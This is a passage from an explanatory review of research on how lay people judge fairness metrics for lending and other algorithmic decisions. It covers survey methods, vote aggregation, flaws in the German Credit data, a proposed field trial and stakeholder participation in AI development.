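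Srivastava and colleagues' 2019 test may have favoured demographic parity because it inferred which metric participants preferred. In another version, with 20 people per scenario, participants saw each metric's result and picked one as their reason. Demographic parity still matched 17 of the 20 in the crime scenario, but only nine in the cancer scenario. The paper counts both as a majority, although nine is less than half.

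The metrics and information on offer explain more. The 2019 experiment's four metrics did not include conditional statistical parity, which 15 of the 18 people in the EARN study put in their top three. That metric compares people with the same legitimate features, but the 2019 tests showed no such features, only race, gender and outcomes. Without them, conditional statistical parity and demographic parity give the same verdict, so the software would have classed supporters of either metric as supporters of demographic parity. One participant said they would have liked to know people's age and education.

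Accuracy also affects people's judgements. Srivastava and colleagues made the two algorithms in each test equally accurate, so participants had little to judge except how the predictions fell across groups. In the job-matching study, one model was often visibly more accurate, because the two models disagreed about two of the ten applicants and only one model was right about each. The teams also asked people to judge different things, since one asked which algorithm was "more discriminatory" and the other asked which was better. Harrison and colleagues found that 39% of their participants rated at least one model as largely unbiased but also largely unfair. Some of them thought a model that wrongly denied bail to 35% of both groups was even-handed but made too many mistakes.

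The setting probably plays some part. *Balancing Act* (Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues, 2024) asked 480 people to rate rankings of eight students for scholarships worth from $8,000 down to $1,000. People preferred rankings that stayed close to the order of the students' grades. Some accepted changes that gave each group a more similar share, because the students' backgrounds differed, but others objected to moving anyone above a student with better grades. People judging a lending model may see a credit record as similar to a grade. However, the setting can't explain why people favoured demographic parity for predictions of reoffending in 2019 but not for bail in 2020. Harrison and colleagues suggest that this difference may be due to how each team displayed the models.

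Sampling is a weaker explanation. The 2019 and 2020 studies recruited from the same website, and politics made little difference in the 2019 study. Chance in a small sample can't explain the credit studies either. If 73% of people put demographic parity first, the probability that none of 18 would do so is less than one in a billion. Yokota and Nakao's sample is unusual, though, because 95% of participants reported having developed a machine learning model.

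People's judgements also depend on why they think groups differ. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, most with a technical background, to rate three versions of a system that detects cancer in patients of two races. In some cases, participants first learned how accurate a model would be if trained on each race separately. When the two figures were equal, or the researchers gave none, participants preferred a system that was equally accurate for both races. When the figures were 95% and 85%, the system that kept this gap received the highest average rating. Participants rated it above a system that was 90% accurate for both races, and usually above one that was 95% accurate for both, even though the last would have made nobody worse off. Tong and colleagues think participants treated the original figures as a reference point.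 Participants may also have doubted that 95% accuracy for both races was achievable.

Participants no longer clearly preferred to keep the gap when the race with better results had also supplied three or 20 times as much training data, which meant they could blame the gap on poor data collection. The study tested equal accuracy, not equal approval rates, so it bears on demographic parity only indirectly. But it suggests that people may support equality between groups they know nothing about, then stop supporting it once they see a difference they consider genuine.

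### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could separate most of these explanations by recruiting everyone from one pool, showing them the same loan applications with each applicant's credit history, and randomly assigning each person to one of eight versions of the experiment. Half the participants would choose between models while software inferred their metric, and half would choose a metric after an explanation. Half of each group would have the four metrics from 2019, and the rest would also have conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. The models would all be equally accurate in half of the versions and differ in accuracy in the others. With 100 people in each version, the experiment would need 800 participants, slightly fewer than the job-matching study had.

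If support for demographic parity comes from having software infer people's answers, that metric will win in every version that uses inference, however many metrics are offered. If support comes from offering only a few metrics, it will collapse under both methods once conditional statistical parity is available. If it comes from the models being equally accurate, it will fall when one model is visibly more accurate. If demographic parity loses in all eight versions, including the one closest to the 2019 design, the likely reason is the credit history or the switch to lending. Researchers could test this by hiding the history and repeating the study with bail decisions.

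At the end, each person in the inference half should see the metric the software assigned to her and say whether she accepts it. She should also be able to answer "none of these".

### Where agreement ends

In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, 1,193 Americans each judged an algorithm for hiring or for bail. Whatever their politics, race or gender, participants approved of algorithms that treated people alike regardless of group and disapproved of those that favoured historically privileged groups. They disagreed about "affirmative" algorithms, which favoured historically marginalised groups. In hiring, more liberal participants trusted and supported these algorithms more. In bail decisions, non-white participants considered them fairer than white participants did. The political difference was not statistically significant for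 bail, nor was the racial difference for hiring.

The researchers attribute the disagreement to different beliefs about who is marginalised. Liberals were more likely to name racial minorities, women and LGBTQ+ people. Two people can therefore agree that an algorithm should not add to an injustice but disagree about whether that injustice exists. Some participants read two paragraphs about past and present discrimination in hiring or bail, but this had no significant effect on how they judged the algorithms.

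People agree on the easy cases. Almost everyone can accept that a bank should not treat two otherwise identical applicants differently because one is a woman. They disagree when the groups have different credit histories and somebody has to decide whether the bank should correct for that. Fairness metrics also conflict in these cases.

Even a clear majority might not settle what is fair. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that surveys like these treat people as good judges of fairness, and their opinions as a "ground truth" for testing metrics. Srivastava and colleagues call their approach descriptive, but also argue that the most appropriate metric is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness. That claim needs a moral argument as well as a survey, because a majority can be prejudiced or badly informed. Even if the objection is right, there is a more modest reason to ask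 people, since a bank can't justify its model to them without knowing what they object to.

### Five opinions and four results

Since people disagree, somebody has to combine their views, and the result can depend on the method. Suppose a bank asks a panel of five to rate four standards for its lending model on a scale from 0 to 10. Ana, Ben and Cal mildly prefer a model built only for accuracy. Dee and Eve feel strongly about fairness, but Eve distrusts the equal opportunity standard because it relies on the bank's old repayment records.

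| Standard | Ana, Ben and Cal | Dee | Eve | First choices | Average rating | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 7 each | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4.2 | 9 |
| Equal opportunity | 6 each | 10 | 1 | 1 | 5.8 | 10 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 5 each | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 6 |
| Demographic parity | 4 each | 9 | 10 | 1 | 6.2 | 5 |

The panel's choice depends on the voting rule, even when its members' views stay the same. Under majority vote, accuracy wins with three of the five first choices. Averaging the ratings puts demographic parity first. Under the Borda count, which gives three points for a first choice, two for a second, one for a third and none for a last, equal opportunity wins by a point and demographic parity comes last. If the panel requires unanimity and each member blocks any option they rate below 5, only conditional statistical parity remains.

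Majority vote ignores how strongly people feel and what they would accept as a second choice. Averaging counts strength of feeling but rewards exaggeration. For example, if Ana, Ben and Cal exaggerated by giving accuracy 10 and everything else 0, accuracy would win with an average of 6. Averaging also assumes that Dee's 9 reflects as strong a preference as Eve's.

The winner of a Borda count, the method WeBuildAI used to combine its participants' models, can depend on which other options are on the list. If the bank removed conditional statistical parity and demographic parity, the two metrics with the fewest points, accuracy would beat equal opportunity by three points to two. Whoever draws up the list of metrics can therefore affect which one wins, even without a vote.

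Requiring unanimity protects everyone from the outcome they like least, but it may produce one that nobody likes much. The result also depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the bank would then keep its accuracy-only model, Ana, Ben and Cal have little reason to compromise. The teams in the EARN study had no such reason to hold out, because they were negotiating about an imaginary policy.

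Some researchers average people's standards instead of their ratings, as Telukunta and colleagues did for the kidney tool. In simulations, their method worked well when everyone held the same standard. When the simulated people were split evenly among the three standards, it gave different answers on different runs. A hospital that ran it once would have received a definite answer about what the public wanted, even though the public had no common view.

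### How a majority can erase concern for fairness

Participants in the job-matching study split far less evenly than the invented panel. The two largest clusters, with 377 and 368 people, held 89% of the participants, and Yokota and Nakao describe both as interested only in performance. The first cluster gave most weight to specificity (the share of unsuccessful applicants whom the model correctly rejects), and the second to precision (the share of recommended applicants who were actually hired).

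This contrast between the two clusters may not mean much. Both measures fall when a model recommends the wrong person, so 20 choices give little evidence for telling them apart. But neither cluster showed a clear preference for or against any measure of fairness.

In a majority vote between performance and everything else, performance would win by 745 people to 92. Of those 92, 22 favoured disparate impact, while 41 gave it low priority and preferred equal opportunity and a simple measure of individual fairness. The other 29 favoured none of the three fairness measures. Averaging preferences would not help either, because the 63 people (7.5% of the sample) who wanted more of some kind of fairness disagreed about which kind. Yokota and Nakao warn that averaging could push minority groups aside in this way.

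The 745 were indifferent to fairness measures, though, not opposed to them. Many might accept a fairer model if it were only slightly less accurate, but a vote on what matters most would not show this. An employer could ask them directly how much accuracy they would give up for fairness. Srivastava and colleagues asked people a similar question about three imaginary algorithms. The first was 94% accurate overall, with a gap of ten percentage points between men and women, the second was 91% accurate with a gap of two points, and the third was 86% accurate with no gap. People put more weight on accuracy for cancer than for flu, and for prison sentences than for bail.

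Yokota and Nakao suggest explaining the importance of fairness to people who care mainly about performance. The two paragraphs on discrimination had no detectable effect, so it is doubtful that a short explanation would change many minds. Explaining things only to participants whose answers the organisers wanted to change would also bias the consultation.

### Protecting the views that lose

The simplest protection is a legal minimum, which excludes unlawful options and so protects people even if they lose a vote or don't take part in one. But it leaves most choices between metrics open, and it can rule out a remedy that a minority wants. The affirmative hiring algorithm in *Laypeople's Attitudes* would probably be illegal in the United States, according to the researchers, while European law might be more permissive.

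Another option is to give extra weight to the people the system affects most. Suppose Dee and Eve belong to the group that the bank refuses most often, and their votes count double. Together they would hold four of the seven votes, but two would go to equal opportunity and two to demographic parity, so accuracy would still come first with three. They would benefit only if there were a run-off. If it were between accuracy and equal opportunity, Eve would back equal opportunity, which would win by four votes to three.

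Extra weight also works badly if organisers assume that everyone in a group thinks alike. In the job-matching study, 84% of the non-white participants (77 of 92) were in the two performance clusters, compared with 90% of the white participants, so performance would have won even if only non-white participants had voted. People who disagree about who is marginalised will also disagree about who deserves the extra votes. Organisers could avoid some of that argument by giving the weight to people with direct experience of the system's errors, such as applicants whom the bank refused and another lender accepted. WeBuildAI's participants, by contrast, gave the most weight to the people who knew the operation best.

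Organisers can also report minority views separately. A bank would publish how many people held each position, how strongly they held it, who they were and what reasons they gave, instead of a single average. This would not change the decision, but a regulator or a court could see which objections the bank had overruled. Small numbers limit what such a report can establish. Yokota and Nakao found that older, better-paid and non-white people were over-represented in the cluster that favoured disparate impact, but the cluster included only four non-white people.

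The report should also cover people who reject all the options, because they may not be a minority. In eight of the 12 versions of the bail experiment, between 58% and 81% of participants preferred a human judge to either model they had seen. A vote between fairness metrics would not have recorded that preference.

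## How far can the studies be trusted?

Most of the evidence on what people find fair comes from participants who answered questions in a single session of an hour or two, with nothing to gain or lose. Van Berkel, Sarsenbayeva and Goncalves (2023), in *The methodology of studying fairness perceptions in Artificial Intelligence*, measured how common such studies are. They searched papers from FAccT and CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. They selected 200 papers from 1,260, and these 200 contained 283 studies.

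They class 91.9% of these as one-off studies. That figure is slightly too high because it includes everything except field studies, even an interview study that lasted 180 days. Still, the median study took no more than a day. Over 85% of all studies at CHI in 2020 were just as short, so fairness researchers are not unusual in this.

### Who takes part

The median study had 34 participants. The average was 183, because a few online surveys were very large.

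| Participants | Studies | Median sample | Share of CHI studies | Share of FAccT studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts and stakeholders | 82 | 16 | 30% | 26% |
| General public | 83 | 25 | 33% | 11% |
| Crowdworkers | 86 | 276 | 30% | 33% |
| AI and interaction-design practitioners | 31 | 21 | 8% | 28% |

The first row includes anyone the researchers recruited for professional expertise, such as healthcare workers, so it doesn't show how many studies involved people a system makes decisions about. The large samples come from crowdworkers recruited on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, whose workers tend to be younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans in general.

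CHI had 23 field studies and FAccT had none. FAccT papers also described participants in less detail, reporting gender in 39% of studies (69% at CHI) and age in 28% (54% at CHI). But 46% of FAccT studies had authors from more than one country, compared with 26% at CHI.

Van Berkel and colleagues could not determine where the participants lived in 36% of the studies. Of the rest, 54% recruited only people in the United States. Two studies had participants from South America and none had any from Africa. Researchers mostly recruit near where they work, which largely explains these figures. A finding that people prefer some fairness metric is therefore often based only on Americans, and nobody knows how well it holds elsewhere.

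The review is broader than its title suggests. Its search terms included "trust", and one of the studies it covers tested a wearable device that estimates a person's risk of falling. Its percentages describe research on attitudes to AI in general, and the share of one-off studies might be different among studies of fairness metrics alone. But the studies in the previous sections give little reason to expect a difference. WeBuildAI, whose participants met the researchers several times over a year, is a rare exception to the one-off pattern.

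A later review found similar gaps in reporting. *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (Tahaei, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) examined 164 papers from four conferences, 32 of them from FAccT. Of the 103 papers that gave any information about participants, 59 reported gender, ten reported ethnicity and three reported income. Participants' incomes would matter in a study on lending, for example, because people who have never needed a loan may judge a refusal differently.

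### Missing replication

An older count cited by van Berkel and colleagues found that only 3% of 891 papers on human-computer interaction repeated an earlier study. In the dispute over demographic parity, for example, the later teams changed several things at once instead of repeating the 2019 experiment exactly, so nobody can tell which change mattered or whether that experiment would give the same result again.

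*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* did better, because the researchers ran the same design for hiring and for bail and could see which results held in both. Most teams lack the resources to run the same study in several countries. Van Berkel and colleagues suggest that a network like the Psychological Science Accelerator, in which more than 500 laboratories run psychology experiments together, could test whether earlier findings on fairness hold up.

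### Whether people understand the metrics

People's preference for a metric means little if they have misunderstood it. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) presented metrics to members of the American public as rules that a manager must follow, then asked nine questions about each rule. One question was whether demographic parity always lets the manager send job offers only to the most qualified applicants. It doesn't, because the most qualified applicants may include more men than women, or the reverse.

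In Saha and colleagues' first survey, 147 people answered nine questions about demographic parity and got 6.2 right on average. In the second, 349 people each saw one of four fairness rules, and the average score was 53%. That is a poor result, since seven of the nine questions offered only two answers and guessing would get about half of those right. The scores for different rules are also hard to compare, because the researchers dropped questions that didn't fit with the others, which left eight for equalized odds but only four for the hardest rule.

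Participants had the most difficulty with equal opportunity, which Saha's team expressed as equal false negative rates. Under this rule, qualified men and qualified women must have the same chance of being turned down. Several participants couldn't see why a manager would turn down qualified people at all. It is mathematically identical to say that qualified men and women must have the same chance of an offer, so some of the difficulty may lie in the wording.

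Participants who admitted mixing the rule with their own ideas of fairness scored lower than those who applied only the rule. People with a university degree scored 14 percentage points higher than people who had not finished school, after allowing for which rule they saw. In the second survey, people's confidence in using the rule was unrelated to their score.

Verheyden and colleagues found a similar mismatch among users of the FairAware dashboard. How well users felt they understood the dashboard correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.26). The test scores also didn't predict who would correctly name the group the software treated worst.

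Even specialists can misinterpret a metric. Verheyden and colleagues define the "impact ratio" as a group's rate of job suggestions divided by the rate for the most favoured group, so a value near 1 means the two rates are nearly equal. Later in the paper, they describe the belief that a high ratio means a fair algorithm as a misunderstanding, but that belief is correct by their own definition.

No validated test exists for this kind of understanding, so each team writes its own, which makes the scores hard to compare. For example, Luo's team used multiple-choice questions, while six of the nine questions about FairAware required written answers.

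### Whether understanding changes what people want

Saha and colleagues found that people who understood a rule better tended to like it less. In the first survey, those who disagreed with demographic parity got 7.0 questions right, and those who agreed got 5.5. The researchers worry that the people who understand least may also be the least likely to protest. But the link was very weak in the larger survey, where a correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1% of the variation in people's answers. Neither survey can show that learning about a rule changes anyone's mind, because education could affect both understanding and opinions.

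*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) describes an earlier survey of students before and after an hour's lecture and discussion on algorithmic fairness. Afterwards, more of them supported using algorithms instead of judges in criminal justice. The lecture may have persuaded the students as well as informed them. To separate these effects, researchers could teach a random half of the participants how each metric works, without arguing for any of them, and compare their choices with those of the other half.

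Verheyden and colleagues recommend giving more weight to the input of participants who understand the metrics. This would keep people who are confidently wrong from steering a group, but if comprehension rises with education, it would also give graduates more say, even though Saha and colleagues expect biased systems to do the most harm to marginalised and less educated people. It would be better to treat a wrong answer as a cue for more explanation, which Verheyden's team also proposes, and then count everyone equally.

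### Whether people would answer the same way next month

Researchers have tested the stability of moral choices most thoroughly for kidney transplants. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two experiments, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, in shuffled order so that people would be less likely to recognise them.

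When nearly everyone agreed on the right choice, people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time. On the three controversial pairs, they departed from it 12 to 14% of the time. (Someone who tossed a coin for all 20 repetitions would depart from her more frequent answer about 41% of the time, so people were far from random, but also far from fixed.)

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. The share of changed answers ranged from 6 to 20% and was highest for difficult choices. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less that person's models agreed. Some people came to consider fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system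 should follow a considered change of mind but ignore the effects of tiredness, and that a record of choices alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

Their sample probably understates the problem. It included only the 404 people, a third of the attentive participants, who came back for at least three sessions, and those who dropped out may answer less carefully.

Choosing between patients is different from choosing between fairness metrics, so these rates may not carry over to lending. If they do, they only partly undermine the methods that infer a person's standard from her choices. People waver most when two options seem equally good, and metric elicitation can tolerate errors of that kind, but not a standard that shifts between sessions. In the first human trial of the method, researchers did not bring participants back weeks later to check whether their standards had shifted.

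A change of wording could affect people's answers as much as the passage of time. Starke and colleagues list several studies that measured perceived fairness with a single question on a five-point or seven-point scale, including surveys of 321 and 394 people. With only one question, researchers can't tell a firm opinion from a careless click. They also can't tell when two people who chose the same number meant different things by "fair", as happened when Cheng's team asked parents and social work students about demographic parity.

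### When people have something at stake

People seem to care how much is at stake even in hypothetical cases. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* cites research in which preferences varied with how risky people considered the decision, and describes a comparison between home loans and holiday loans.

A personal stake also affects people's judgements. Wang, Harper and Zhu told workers on Mechanical Turk that the site was trying out an algorithm to award a qualification that gives access to better-paid tasks. They showed each worker the algorithm's error rates for different demographic groups, then randomly told them that they had passed or failed. Workers who were told they had passed rated the algorithm as fairer. This effect was larger than that of making the algorithm equally accurate for every group, though it was weaker among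 people with more education. The researchers revealed only at the end that the decision was invented.

A bank that asks its customers whether its model is fair will therefore get better ratings from those it approved, and it could raise its average rating by approving more people. Answers from people with a real loan at stake are also not automatically truer than answers about an imaginary case. Someone who doesn't yet know whether she will get a loan may be better placed to choose a rule for everybody, though someone who has just been refused knows more about how a refusal affects people.

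*Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical* (Peng, Naecker and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment to measure how far people's hypothetical choices differ from their choices when real money is involved, but it reports no results. A thousand crowdworkers would copy out handwritten lines and then choose between ways of sharing out a bonus. For half of them the choice would be hypothetical, and for the other half one randomly drawn vote would decide the actual payments. Half of each group would also see how much each scheme would pay out. Sharing out bonuses raises some of the same questions as lending. For example, demographic parity would require bonuses that don't depend on a worker's group.

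### The German Credit data

Some problems come from the data participants look at. Luo and colleagues used the German Credit data in all three of their studies. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counts 35 uses of this data in fairness papers, making it the field's third most popular dataset, after Adult and COMPAS. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) has since built a new collection of loan applications on it.

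The 1,000 records come from a bank in southern Germany and date from 1973 to 1975. They include only people who received a loan, and whoever compiled them deliberately included a far higher share of bad borrowers than the bank really had. The description that long accompanied the data was also wrong, as the statistician Ulrike Grömping documented in a 2019 report. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) is a corrected version based on her work. The repository also hosts the original, which, according to the repository, "suffers from severe errors in the coding information".

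The most damaging error concerns sex. The data combine sex and marital status in one feature, and one code covers both single men and women who are or have been married, so sex can't be determined for everyone even in the corrected version. The old description assigned that code to women alone. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) counts 310 women and 690 men, but an unknown number of those "women" are single men. Researchers kept making this mistake after the correction. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) splits the combined feature into marital status and sex as though the old labels were right.

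A simple calculation shows how such a mix-up can hide discrimination. Let $a$ be the share of men among the people labelled as women, and $b$ the share of women among those labelled as men. If the model approves mislabelled people at the same rate as others of their sex, then

$$\text{Measured gap} = (1 - a - b) \times \text{True gap}$$

If half of the people labelled as women were men and a tenth of those labelled as men were women, a real gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 4. In practice the mislabelling could shrink or exaggerate the gap, because single men may differ from married men in age, income and debts. The two-point gap between men's and women's approval rates in the example from Luo's team might therefore be smaller than the real one, or have little to do with sex.

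The old description also swaps the labels for foreign workers, so more than 95% of the borrowers appear to be foreign. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* notes that this leaves numerical results unchanged, since swapping two labels doesn't change the size of a gap. But it does change which group seems to be losing out, which matters more in a study where people read the labels and react to them than in one where only a computer processes them. With the labels corrected, a test set of 200 applicants would contain fewer than ten foreign workers, too few to measure a gap.

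Much of the human-centred evidence still holds. The mix-up doesn't affect results on age, which has its own column. People's reasons for wanting men and women treated equally, and their objections to particular features, don't depend on who was really a woman in the data. But the data is old, and that probably influenced which features they objected to. For example, many participants in *I think this is fair* objected to the telephone feature, which referred to a 1970s landline. Participants shown a current lender's features would have produced a different list of objections.

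The COMPAS data, which Jung's team and Shah used, record whether people were rearrested, not whether they reoffended. If the police watch one group more closely, a model's error rates can be equal across groups in the data but unequal in reality.

### What would count as success

Even if all these problems were solved, researchers would still need to agree on how to tell whether a bank's model improved after it was rebuilt around applicants' views. Taka's team compared fairness metrics before and after people gave feedback. Lee's team looked at where the donated food would go and whether participants trusted the result. Nakao's team asked bank staff whether they found the interface useful. Each measure is reasonable, but a project can succeed on one and fail on another.

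| Aim | Typical evidence | How a bank could do well without becoming fairer |
|---|---|---|
| Better metric scores | A smaller gap between groups | Pick a metric its model already nearly meets |
| Greater acceptance | Ratings of fairness or trust | Survey mainly the customers it approved |
| Fewer complaints | Number of complaints and appeals | Make it harder to complain |
| Better decisions | Fewer defaults and fewer good payers refused | Report only defaults, since nobody sees the good payers it refused |

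Some of these aims can conflict. For example, a clear explanation of the model might lead to more complaints because applicants would know what to object to, which would count as a failure by one measure and a success by another.

Researchers disagree about what equity means. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness*, examined 202 papers on equity and found that only 27% defined the term. Those that did used three kinds of definition, based on what people need, what they contribute, or everyone getting the same. A lending scheme that helped the poorest applicants could count as equitable under a definition based on need but not under one based on contribution.

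### A study that would answer the objections

A convincing trial would need a real lender. The trial could recruit 200 recent loan applicants in two countries, at least half of whom had been refused, and divide them into eight panels of 25. Each panel would choose the features, metrics and thresholds for a lending model, within the law, or could reject all the options as unacceptable. For comparison, eight teams of analysts would make the same choices in their usual way. If the panels reached very different results, the lender would know that a single panel's view was partly due to chance.

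The lender would choose one panel and one team of analysts at random and put both their models into use, so that everyone had a real stake. Panel members would know this from the start. They would take a short test on the metrics and get more explanation of anything they got wrong. They would judge the same cases at the beginning, after a month and after six months, with some questions reworded. The researchers would record whether each member had a loan, to check how far self-interest explained the answers.

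The lender would then run both models on every new application for a year. When the models agreed, it would follow them, so nobody would get a loan that both had refused. When they disagreed, it would choose one at random to follow. Suppose 20,000 people applied and the models disagreed about 2,000 of them, half in each direction. About 500 people approved only by the panel's model would get loans, and so would about 500 approved only by the analysts' model. With groups of this size, the lender would detect a difference of nine percentage points in repayment about four times out of five.

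Repayment alone can't show which model is fairer. The main outcome would be the judgment of several hundred other applicants, none from the panels, who would review a sample of the disputed cases with identifying details altered. They would see what each model decided and, where there was a loan, whether the borrower repaid. Without knowing which model was which, they would say which had treated people more fairly, or that neither had. With about 550 clear choices, the study could usually detect a split of 56 to 44. The researchers would also publish complaints, defaults and the gaps between groups, and would commit to all these measures before the trial began.

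The design would reveal nothing about applicants whom both models refused, and it would test only one pair of models. Applicants would also have to accept that chance might decide their loan, and regulators might not allow this. Finding a lender would probably be hardest, because it would have to let a panel of its customers, half of whom it had turned away, write the rules for a year.

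## Does stakeholder input reach the systems in use?

Few companies come close to letting customers write the rules for a lending model. Many consult people while building AI systems, but mainly to find out whether customers will buy and be able to use a product. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared these consultations with the goals set for them in official guidance.

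### Official guidance and company practice

The researchers read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, the World Economic Forum and Amnesty International. They left out guidance from companies to avoid mixing commercial aims with public ones. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI. Most questions were about one system the person had worked on, so that the answers would describe real projects rather than good intentions. The researchers also interviewed ten of the 130 for about an hour each.

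The documents list five benefits of involving stakeholders. The last column of the table shows Kallina and colleagues' own estimate, based on the survey and interviews, of how far companies' current practices help to achieve each one.

| Benefit | Organisations that mention it, out of 29 | Contribution of current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Giving affected people more power over decisions | 26 | Very low |
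| Understanding the setting in which the system will work | 26 | Medium, but limited in scope |
| Anticipating risks | 22 | Medium, but limited in scope |
| Public understanding and trust | 16 | Very low |
| Public scrutiny and monitoring | 15 | Low, and limited in scope |

The scope of stakeholder input is limited because companies learn mostly from the people who buy or use their systems. They look mostly for legal, financial and reputational risks to themselves.

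### Whom companies ask, and why

Participants most often said they involved stakeholders to understand their needs (58%) or concerns (52%), make the system easier to use (48%) or meet customers' expectations (41%). Only 11% wanted to give some control to the people the system affects. Just 28% cited legal requirements, but those who did ranked them high.

The companies chose people to suit these aims. Typical users took part in 58% of the projects and outside experts in the subject in 23%. Although 32% of participants said their system affects people who don't use it, only 11% had involved any of them. For a lending model, the loan officer is the user, and the applicant is affected without using it. Similarly, 28% said their system affects the general public, but only 4% had involved it.

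Kallina and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that companies were more likely to involve a group they expected to affect. Their test could easily have missed a difference, because only about five of the 130 people (4%) had involved the public. But even if all five worked on systems that affect the public, about 31 of the 36 people with such systems had not involved the public.

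Most consultation also comes late. The most common methods were testing a prototype (42%) and testing ease of use (41%), and by that stage a company has usually settled what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objective together with users or other affected people. Nearly all said that their own managers or a client's managers had set it, and only three had asked outsiders whether it was worth pursuing. A bank that worked this way might ask applicants whether they understood its refusal letter without asking them which refusals are fair.

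### What discourages broader consultation

Eight of the ten interviewees said what stakeholders wanted could conflict with the company's commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with what their managers or colleagues already believed. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". The same person had told managers about a serious risk to a vulnerable group and found that they cared only about bad publicity. Nearly half the interviewees said it was hard to get their company to act on what it had learned.

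The study covers responsible AI in general, so it doesn't show how often companies consult people about fairness. Lending illustrates the conflict of interest. A bank gains from hearing about good payers it wrongly refused, since they are lost business. It gains much less from hearing that applicants want a smaller gap between groups, or want it to drop a feature that predicts repayment, because either change may cost it money. The applicants with the most to say about refusals also didn't become its customers.

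The sample was mostly male and British. Ninety-nine of the 130 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The site had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers relied mainly on screening questions about people's experience. They advertised the survey as being about stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who favour it. They expect that a less interested sample would show even less of the consultation recommended in the guidance.

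The pace of development may also leave too little time for meaningful engagement, according to Partnership on AI's *What This Resource is For*, part of a draft guide for commercial developers. The guide cautions that engagement can't remove harms inherent in a technology.

Kallina and colleagues think legal pressure could do a lot to change this, because companies already take compliance seriously. They suggest requiring companies to report, at the start of a project, how they agreed the system's objective with the people affected. Their figures give this some support, since legal requirements ranked high wherever they applied. But companies that consult people only to comply may do no more than the law requires, so a lot depends on how lawmakers word the duty.

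### Projects that do give people influence

Public bodies and charities have different incentives, and some of them give people more say. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) describes an online atlas of 131 participatory AI projects, 95 of them from an earlier review. To qualify, a project must develop, use or maintain an AI system and have a documented way for affected people, community representatives or frontline workers to influence decisions about that system. User testing without such influence doesn't count, and neither does a general commitment to ethics.

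More than half of the projects are in the United States (35), Britain (16), Canada (13) and Kenya (7). These figures are approximate. The paper's regional totals give North America only 38 projects, fewer than the 48 listed for the United States and Canada, perhaps because projects in several regions are counted separately. The searches used mainly English and German sources, so the atlas is more likely to include projects from countries that publish in those languages. Mushkani therefore warns against reading the map as a census.

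The atlas also records the stages at which people took part. Many projects involve people at more than one.

| Stage | Projects | Share of 131 | What people might decide about a lending model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 | 65% | Whether to automate small loans at all |
| Governance | 72 | 55% | Who hears complaints and can suspend the model |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% | Whether its refusals are acceptable |
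| Data collection | 37 | 28% | Which past records the bank may use |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% | Which branches use it, and with what human review |
| Design | 24 | 18% | What applicants see and can challenge |
| Model training | 16 | 12% | Which cases or corrections the model learns from |
| Model development | 9 | 7% | Which features and fairness constraints go into it |

Kallina and colleagues found almost the reverse in companies, where outsiders mostly join after the objective is fixed. The two studies cover different organisations, with the atlas concentrating on public, civic and humanitarian projects. The atlas also includes only projects that offer participants influence, so it can't show what share of all AI projects work this way.

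The bottom rows matter most for research on fairness metrics. Taka's team retrained a model on lay people's feedback, and Jung's team turned students' judgements into constraints on a model. These methods belong to the two stages where participation is rarest. Public documents may contain little about training, which would make the figures too low. People can also influence fairness without changing the model, for example by choosing the metric an auditor applies at the evaluation stage, but they then depend on the developer to fix any problems the auditor finds.

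### How well the atlas documents influence

Every project in the atlas has at least two sources, and 98 of the 131 have the top grade for evidence, but Mushkani treats only 70 as core cases. Another 37 are labelled "cautious", and 24 are candidates for review. Many of these 24 concern policy or oversight, where it is hard to tell whether people are influencing an AI system or only discussing AI.

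The grades apply to the documents, though, so a well-documented project may still have ignored its participants. Mushkani looks for signs that input changed a decision, not merely that a consultation took place, but doesn't report how many projects had input that did. Some borderline cases qualified because of governance documents, such as an entry in a city's public register of algorithms with documented oversight. Such oversight gives people a way to influence decisions, but it doesn't show that anyone has used it successfully.

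Mushkani proposes that future records state, at a minimum, the stage at which people took part, who they were, which decisions they influenced and how. A bank's entry might read: "Twenty-five applicants, half of whom had been refused credit, reviewed the model before launch. They asked the bank to stop using telephone ownership. The credit committee agreed, and engineers removed it in May." An outsider could check each of those claims. Publishing the requests that the bank turned down would be even more useful.

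### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, treats AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Before using such a system, a bank must assess its impact on fundamental rights. The same duty applies to insurers that use AI to price life and health cover, public bodies, and private companies that provide public services. A private employer that uses AI to sort job applications doesn't have to make this assessment unless it provides a public service.

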